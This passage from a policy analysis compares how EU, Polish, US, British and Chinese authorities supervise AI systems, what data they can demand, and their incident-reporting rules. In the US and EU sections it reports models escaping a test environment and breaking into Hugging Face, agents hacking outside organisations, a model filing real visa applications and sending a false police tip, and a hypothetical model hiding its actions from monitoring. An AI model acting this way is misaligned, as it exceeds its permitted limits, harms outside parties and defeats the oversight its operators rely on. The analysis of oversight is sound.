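Poland looked for a compromise in a draft law of June 2025, which would set up an AI commission with a chair, two deputies and four members from the regulators for competition, finance, communications and broadcasting. Hajduk, in *Unfinished Architecture?*, sees the benefit of using existing expertise but worries about divided loyalties. Members may be lenient with the sectors they come from, and the regulators that send them may use AI that the commission has to investigate. The data protection authority would attend without a vote, although it would apparently be bound by the commission's formal opinions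 on the law. Hajduk also notes that an earlier version of the draft would have funded the commission from fines, giving it a reason to prefer fines to other remedies.

Dividing the job by what each body can see and change seems more workable. Sector regulators would supervise the uses of AI in their own fields. A central body would supervise the providers of general-purpose models and lend its specialists to the sector regulators. This is compatible with Tutt's view that a central agency would add value even if other agencies kept primary responsibility for particular technologies.

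### Three authorities and one lending model

Suppose a bank decides on small loans with a system that it built on another company's general-purpose model. After the company updates the model, the system's refusal rate rises from 20% to 30% for applicants over 60 but stays at 20% for younger applicants. The financial supervisor could claim the case because a bank is using the system, the data protection authority because the system judges people by their personal data, and a central AI authority because the fault may lie in the general-purpose model.

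The table compares typical versions of the three bodies.

| Criterion | Financial supervisor | Data protection authority | Central AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Over the bank, but usually not over the model's provider | Over both, where they handle personal data | Over the provider |
| Technical skill | Knows lending better than AI models | Knows people's rights better than lending | Knows AI models better than lending |
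| Independence | May be too close to the banks | Strong | May be too close to a few large developers |
| Secrecy | Used to banks' confidential figures | Used to personal data | Has to learn to protect both, and trade secrets too |
| Coverage | Financial firms | All sectors, for personal data | All sectors, through the models |
| Legitimacy | Established, but borrowers may see it as the banks' regulator | Established as a defender of individuals | Still has to earn it |

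None of the candidates is best on every criterion, and without a rule to coordinate them, they may give conflicting orders or each wait for the others to act. For example, the financial supervisor might tell a bank to keep all refused applications for five years so that the supervisor can compare them, while the data protection authority tells the bank to delete them after one year.

A lead-authority rule prevents this by naming in advance the body that runs the case and gives the orders. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority when banks use high-risk AI in their financial services.

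With a rule like this, the financial supervisor would take the lead. It could have the bank run 1,000 past applications through both versions of the model, keeping everything else the same. If the new version refused many more of the older applicants, the update would be the likely cause. The supervisor could then order the bank to have an employee review every refusal until someone fixes the fault. Before telling the bank how long to keep the applications, it would consult the data protection authority, which might have ten days to object. They might agree on two years, with names removed. The supervisor would also send the test results to the central AI authority, which would deal with the provider and check whether insurers or employers using the same model had similar problems.

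The law also needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a joint committee with a deadline. And the lead may be reluctant to act. The bank regulators that Bar-Gill and Warren describe rarely used their powers to protect borrowers. A financial supervisor may likewise care more about whether people repay their loans than about whom the bank turns away. So the data protection authority should be able to require the lead to open a case or explain in writing why it will not.

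With a lead authority, the bank builds one data link where it might otherwise need three. The financial supervisor receives the data and passes on to the other two authorities what the law entitles them to see.

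## Who supervises AI in the European Union, and what data it can demand

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides supervision among many bodies. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office within the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models. These bodies can demand a lot of data, sometimes including source code, and can order a company to withdraw a product. But the Act does not give them a standing data link, so they have to request data or wait for a company to report an incident.

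Most of the data duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. Household insurance claims are not on the list, so most of these duties probably would not apply to a European version of Allianz's Nemo.

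### Which authority supervises what

The table follows the current text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 74* and the European Commission's *Article 75*.

| AI model or system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose model, with some exceptions | AI Office |
| Systems within very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
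| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | Usually the existing authority for that product |
| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for policing, border control, courts and elections | Data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
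| Other systems | The market surveillance authority that each country names |

One company can have several supervisors, and so can one AI system. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring system but not its software for sorting job applications, because hiring is not a financial service. If a law firm in Lyon uses a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, the AI Office supervises the maker and a French authority supervises the law firm.

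The AI Act makes data protection authorities the default supervisors only where the state exercises power over people, as in policing. Even there, a member state may choose another body.

National authorities may also take measures against any AI system that presents a risk, even if it is not on the high-risk list, according to a recital reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*.

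### Late authorities

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A country with more than one must also choose a single point of contact for the public and for other governments. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only five of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had chosen theirs but not yet completed the formalities. The other 19 entries were blank, including those for France, Germany and Poland. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that also counted eight notifications by March.

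A country with a blank entry may still have an authority. Denmark's entry was blank, but in 2025 the country passed a law that gave the job to its Agency for Digital Government. Other countries may have appointed one since April. The Commission can start legal proceedings against those that have not.

The contact points differ widely. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Lithuania its communications regulator and Ireland a government minister. A company that sells the same hiring software in all four countries may therefore deal with officials with very different skills and different degrees of independence from the government.

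### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the national authorities were late. It also blamed the late arrival of the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the rules now start on 2 August 2028.

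The postponed rules include every duty to keep logs or hand them over. The duties to monitor systems after sale and to report serious incidents kept their original date and have applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not take effect until December 2027. Until then, it is unclear which companies must comply.

High-risk systems put on the market before the new dates may stay outside the Act for much longer, because it applies to them only once their design changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release early. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other older systems, much depends on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it does, most will come under the rules within a year or two, but otherwise some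 may never have to comply.

The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role. Previously, the Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had made both the system and its underlying model. It now has exclusive authority over such systems, including when the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group, and over AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the system and the model, including those for critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and financial services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these changes took effect on 2 August 2026.

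### The records that companies must keep

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their working life. The log must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and check how it is running. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems largely decide what to log, so a log from hiring software might show that the software processed an application but not what score it gave.

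Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires something different. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months is short for harm that takes time to notice, such as a bias in lending that may show up only after a year of refusals. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order a company to preserve data that the Office needs for an assessment. Article 74, which sets out the national authorities' powers over AI, contains no equivalent.

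Article 72 comes closest to requiring telemetry. For as long as a high-risk system is in use, its provider must collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers. But the data goes to the provider, not to the authority. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding template as originally planned. This gives providers more flexibility but may make it harder for an authority to compare their figures.

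### What national authorities can request

From December 2027, a national authority can require the provider of an Annex III system to give it access to the system's logs. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, the authority has to give reasons, and the provider only has to hand over logs it controls. If a customer runs the software on its own servers, the provider may have no logs, and the authority would have to ask the customer for them. Deployers such as this customer must cooperate, and the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, lets authorities demand data from them too.

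Article 74 also lets authorities remotely carry out unannounced inspections and obtain and test products. Providers must give them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test it, where appropriate through an API. These datasets help authorities understand why a system behaves as it does. For example, an authority could check whether a hiring system's datasets included enough successful older applicants. But the datasets do not show how the system treats applicants once it is in use.

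Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets and probably hinder the authority little in most cases, because it can often learn less about a modern AI system's behaviour from the code than from a well-designed test.

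If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Within 30 days, the Office must supply the information it considers relevant, which may not be everything the authority asked for.

The Omnibus directs equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights to ask the market surveillance authority for documents. If the authority does not have the documents, it must request them from the company. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

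### Incident reports

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate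 measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

Some providers already have to report incidents under other EU laws with equivalent duties, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an AI authority that wants to know about all incidents will need the other regulators to share their reports.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", report serious incidents to the AI Office. Their duty, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is to report "without undue delay", with no deadline in days. The Commission has published a template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may encourage companies to report, but reporting still depends on their noticing the problem and recognising it as serious.

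### The AI Office's access to models

The AI Office can request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if that information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts. The Office does not have to meet the two conditions that national authorities face, so in some cases it could get a frontier model's code more easily than a national authority could get the code of a hiring tool.

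In an evaluation, the Office can put its own questions to the model and study the answers. To learn what the public is doing with the model, it has to ask the provider for records or summaries.

The Omnibus gives the Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to provide access to a system. It can also ask for information through a simple request, which a company may decline, or require it through a formal decision. If a company defies such a decision, the Office can charge it up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day it does so.

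The Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough staff with technical expertise.

### How the EU has used these powers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The month before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

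Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described them to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

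On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an internal test. The opposing argument is that the exemption was never meant for tests that damage other people's computers.

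None of these reports mentions a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation. National authorities cannot demand logs under Article 21 until it begins to apply in December 2027. They may have used their other powers without having reported it yet, because they report to the Commission only once a year.

### Why this does not amount to a data link

Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities inspect and test an AI system remotely, but it does not provide for them to receive data from it continuously, although the Commission's page on these authorities lists "remote monitoring" among their powers. Article 74 also provides for access through an API. An API could carry a continuous stream, but this one is for documents and development datasets, and only as far as the authority needs them for its tasks.

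An authority might try to get an ongoing supply of data through repeated requests, for example by asking every Monday for the previous week's logs. The AI Act does not rule this out. But the authority must give reasons for each request, and a company could object that a general wish to monitor is not a valid reason. No court can settle this until Article 21 takes effect.

The AI Office has more scope. Under the Omnibus, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding. A company might offer to send weekly error rates, and if the Office made that commitment binding, it could penalise the company for stopping. The Office would then receive regular data, but only from one company at a time and only after something had gone wrong.

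EU lawmakers have required online platforms to send a steady flow of data about their content-moderation decisions to a database. For AI, they gave authorities strong powers to intervene but little data. An authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, which is limited direction in the NRC's terms. But it does not routinely receive even the weekly figures that an agency that only monitors would need to know when to act.

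A link to every high-risk system would give a small authority far more data than it could read, much of it about people who have done nothing wrong. Requests limit collection to cases where someone already suspects a problem, but the authority then learns little about faults that nobody has noticed.

### A complaint about hiring software

Suppose in January 2028 a company releases hiring software that runs on another company's general-purpose model. An employer installs the software on its own servers. On 10 January, it rejects a 58-year-old applicant minutes after she applies. By spring, several people her age have told her the same thing happened to them, and she complains to the national authority.

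| Date in 2028 | Step | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | The applicant complains | None for the authority to respond |
| 16 May | The authority requests logs from the software company, which has none, and then from the employer | None, so the authority allows two weeks |
| 30 May | The employer delivers the logs | It must keep those from 10 January until at least 10 July |
| 13 June | The authority asks the AI Office for information about the model | 30 days for the AI Office to reply |
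| 13 July | The AI Office replies, and the authority sends its findings to the software company | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond |
| 27 July | The authority orders the company to correct the software | At most 15 working days for the correction |
| 17 August | The company has corrected the software, or the authority restricts its sale | Three months for other countries or the Commission to object to a restriction |

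The logs might not contain applicants' ages, so in early June the authority compares the logs with the employer's files. It also sends the software pairs of applications that differ only in the date of birth, and the software ranks the older applicant lower in most pairs. The software company blames the underlying model, and the authority needs the AI Office because the model's provider refuses to explain how it trained the model.

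The case takes 107 days from complaint to correction, even though everyone meets the deadlines. If the employer receives 1,000 applications a week, the faulty software processes about 15,000 in that time. If the applicant had waited until late July to complain, the employer could already have deleted the log of her application.

An incident report could speed things up. Age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, so it can count as a serious incident. If the software company learned of the discrimination from the authority's letter of 16 May, it would have to report the incident by 31 May, and the authority would have to take measures by 7 June. The company might reply that nobody had yet shown its software was at fault.

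If one company had made both the software and the model, the AI Office would have exclusive competence over that company, and the national authority could only ask the Office to look into the matter. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. If the authority had passed on the complaint on the day it arrived, the Office might not answer until 2 September, about two weeks after the correction in the other case.

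## Who supervises AI in the United States, Britain and China

None of these three countries has a general AI law like the EU's. The US government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies that build frontier models, though a few states have made incident reporting mandatory. Britain leaves supervision to its existing regulators and has an institute that tests models but cannot demand access to them. China has binding rules, and companies must file many AI services with the state before the public can use them. In all three countries, authorities tend to learn more about a model before its release than about what it does afterwards.

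### The US order on frontier models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which gave the NSA its role in testing frontier models, is mainly about the damage that AI models could do to computer systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build classified tests. The NSA's director uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and must consult other officials, but the order sets no threshold.

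A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days just before releasing the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. For example, a developer that plans to give a model to banks on 1 March 2027 could let the government start testing it on 30 January. The order does not set how much later the developer may release the model to the public.

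An earlier draft went further. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

The order neither authorises nor forbids mandatory licensing. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, and a later president or Congress could still require licences.

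The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop its members from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that the flaws they find are real, and decide which to repair first. It gathers information about flaws in ordinary software, so it could be very useful to a water company whose control software has a flaw, but it would not tell anyone that a chatbot had started giving bad medical advice.

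The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

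The order also does not cover supervision after release. Once the trusted partners have the model, the order gives the government no right to see how they or anyone else use it.

### Who gets access to new models

According to news reports in July 2026, the White House was deciding who got access to new models. The White House denied that it approves releases.

These accounts may not contradict each other. Under the order, the government works with developers to choose the trusted partners, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Helping to pick these early users gives the government a say in who gets a model, even if it never formally approves the release. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much say it has, because the government has not published the framework it agreed with developers.

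The government has also gone beyond requests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, though the Service doesn't name the legal basis. This was limited direction, in the terms the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used after Three Mile Island, whereas the order provides for little more than monitoring before release. A developer that has seen this happen may not regard the next request as entirely voluntary.

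### Testing after release

CAISI, the NIST centre whose workshops discussed monitoring, has better access to released models. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Service adds that the agreements do not cover every frontier developer and do not require the results to be published.

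Access after release has been useful. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that together could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

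People who test a released model choose the questions themselves. They can find out that an attack is possible, but they would need the company's records to find out whether anybody has tried it.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This may only speed up communication, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish a result that embarrasses a company the White House favours.

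### The task force under Jay Clayton

In early October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies. Its job is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It also aims to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

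*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Later that month, Clayton said that recommendations would come soon but would not promise a date. *美国人工智能事务主管* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists three committees: reporting and response, led by Emil Michael of the defence department; critical infrastructure, led by Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and enforcement and accountability, led by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

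Incident reporting could be the part of the task force's work that matters most for supervision. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. So for now, a company that doesn't report an incident might not be breaking any law.

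The demand followed incidents at Anthropic that *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes. A model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a strict reporting deadline starting at discovery would have shortened it by days at most.

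The day after the task force's first meeting, the NSA, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on such incidents (NSA, 2026). They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Cases in which an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving fall mainly under ordinary cybersecurity. Hoefer adds that the guidance covers near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents, and that the agencies ask companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

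This is a good basis for a reporting system, but the guidance concerns the training and evaluation of agents. Much remains undecided for AI in general use. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing incident information and dividing duties between developers, deployers and users as future work.

Six companies also promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in an accord they signed with Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each set up an internal team to monitor model safety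 and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

An external auditor could examine systems in use and see far more than a government tester does. However, the auditors have no deadline, and the published commitments do not include sharing their findings with the government. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators would work for the companies too, but a government could take away their licences.

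The strongest federal power to obtain data about running AI systems is probably section 6(b) of the law that created the FTC, which lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots before and after release. Companies must answer such an order, but they do so only once, and their answers start to go out of date with the next model update.

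### California and New York

California's SB 53 is the first US state law written for frontier models, and its main duties have applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

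The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's visa applications would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the model does not seem to have deceived anyone at Anthropic. Federal officials learned of the applications because Anthropic chose to tell them.

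SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Most authorities never see this information, which is useful because companies often use a new model for their own research long before they sell it. But the office receives the developer's assessment without the records behind it, so it can't check whether the assessment is right.

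The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also need review, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and a dangerous model trained below it would fall outside the law.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and from 1 January 2027 large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

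If a developer establishes on 1 March 2027 that its model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and the case meets both laws' definitions, the developer must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Neither law gives the office that receives the report a standing right to inspect the model or its logs, so the office would have to rely on the developer's account or on the attorney general opening a case.

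The federal government may try to remove these laws. In an executive order of December 2025, the president told the US attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. Removing the laws would leave a large gap unless Congress replaced them, because the federal arrangements for frontier models contain no binding duty to report.

### Britain

Britain has no AI regulator. In a 2023 policy paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, but did not write the principles into law. The Financial Conduct Authority therefore supervises a bank's lending model under financial law. The Information Commissioner's Office supervises any system that handles personal data, and the medicines regulator supervises diagnostic software under the rules for medical devices.

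These older laws determine how much they can see of a system in use, which is sometimes a good deal. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices, including software, have had to collect data on how their products perform in use and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The FCA can demand records from the firms it regulates. In 2025 it also started a scheme in which firms that apply can test AI systems on real customers while its staff follow the results. This is close to watching a system in use, but only for a limited time.

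The case of My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, shows how a regulator can act without an AI law. Snapchat's owner, Snap, offered the chatbot to all its users in April 2023. In October, the Information Commissioner's Office warned in a preliminary notice that Snap might have to stop offering it in Britain, because the company seemed not to have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap then carried out a fuller assessment. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, 13 months after the release, and millions of people could use the chatbot throughout that time.

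Sector regulators have less power over the companies that supply the underlying models. This problem is partly solved in finance, where the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and the financial regulators can then demand information from it directly. A hospital regulator has no comparable power over a company whose general-purpose model is built into products made by others.

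The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, fills some of this gap. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. It has many skilled staff and good relations with the leading developers, but no statutory powers, so a developer can refuse it access, grant access too late to be useful or ignore what it finds. Its access also depends partly on other governments, since the United States has asked to receive new models before Britain. Like CAISI, it can test a released model but has no right to see how people are using that model.

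Debate over a bill is largely about whether to change this. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models when it won the 2024 election, but Britain still had no such law in December 2026. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had a broader scope and proposed an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

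Supporters of legislation argue that voluntary access works only while companies want it to. They can point to a 2024 Politico report that several leading developers had not given the institute access before release, despite promises at a summit the year before. Opponents worry that companies will release their models elsewhere first and that Parliament would write rules for technology that soon changes. Giving the institute's scientists the power to issue fines could also hurt its work, because developers may speak less freely to them.

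A bill could reduce that risk by giving the institute a right of access to models and leaving penalties to another body. To improve supervision after release, the law would also have to cover incident reports and records of use, which matter as much for an ordinary product built on a model as for the model.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct powers of any body described here, though it has mainly focused on what the public reads and sees. It runs two overlapping filing systems.

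Since March 2022, companies in China whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of starting the service. Each filing includes the algorithm's type, its purpose and the company's own assessment of its risks. The CAC therefore has a register of which companies run which algorithms, but the entries are descriptions and do not change as the algorithms run.

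China has had separate rules for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, since August 2023. A company generally needs to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. It applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can test the model and forwards the application to the national CAC. A company that only connects its app to another company's model can register with the provincial office through a simpler process if that model has already completed the full one. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing and another 105 had registered.

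A technical standard requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and unreliable information. They must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Companies must also use a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

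The CAC receives much less information once a service is running. Companies must employ people to monitor the content, and after an important update they repeat the assessment themselves. If they find illegal content, they have to remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Chinese cybersecurity law also requires them to keep network logs for at least six months. During an inspection, the CAC can demand technical help, data, and an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

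Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, normally within four hours. These include incidents caused by software defects, so an AI failure that brought down an important service might count, but a decline in the quality of a model's advice to thousands of people probably would not.

The generative AI rules do not apply to systems that a company uses only internally, so they do not cover a bank's own credit-scoring model, although it may matter more to a borrower than any chatbot. The EU's list of high-risk systems, by contrast, includes credit scoring and leaves out most chatbots.

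China's approach shows that a government can make companies describe and test hundreds of AI services before launch. It is less clear whether this makes the models safer, because the CAC publishes lists of approved services but little about failed tests or later faults. An authority that can demand user data to find unsafe advice can also use that power to find political dissent.

### What each authority can see of a system in use

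The table leaves out cars, for which China and California have separate data rules.

| Authority | Before release | In use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Models that developers choose to share | Tests by agreement, incidents that companies disclose, and answers to occasional FTC orders |
| California's emergency office | Summaries of risks from developers' internal use | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
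| New York's AI office, from 2027 | Little beyond developers' published safety plans | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models that developers choose to share | Tests of released models |
| Britain's sector regulators | Depends on the sector | Records from the firms they regulate, and incident reports in some sectors |
| China's CAC | Security assessments and its own tests | Company reports of illegal content, and logs and other data on request |

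None of these bodies regularly receives measurements from general-purpose AI systems. Everything in the right-hand column starts when someone notices a problem or an official decides to look for one.

Suppose people in all three countries use a general chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a day about medicines, and one answer in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose. An update then raises this rate to five in 1,000, so the number of dangerous answers rises from 200 a day to 1,000.

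Tests before release would probably miss the change. In a sample of 1,000 medical questions, testers would expect about one dangerous answer from the old version and five from the new one, and both would easily meet a pass mark of 90%.

After release, the authorities would still be unlikely to hear about the wrong doses. These do not fit the US definition of a control incident, because the chatbot has only answered questions. Nor do they fit California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits largely on its own, and models that evade control. The British and American medical regulators would have authority over the chatbot only if the company had designed or marketed it for medical use. The CAC could demand the logs, but it would first need a reason to suspect this chatbot.

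The company, however, might find the fault within days by comparing how often users complained about answers on medicines before and after the update. If an authority received the same count every week, labelled with the model version, it could ask about the increase without reading any conversations.

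## Choosing which data to collect

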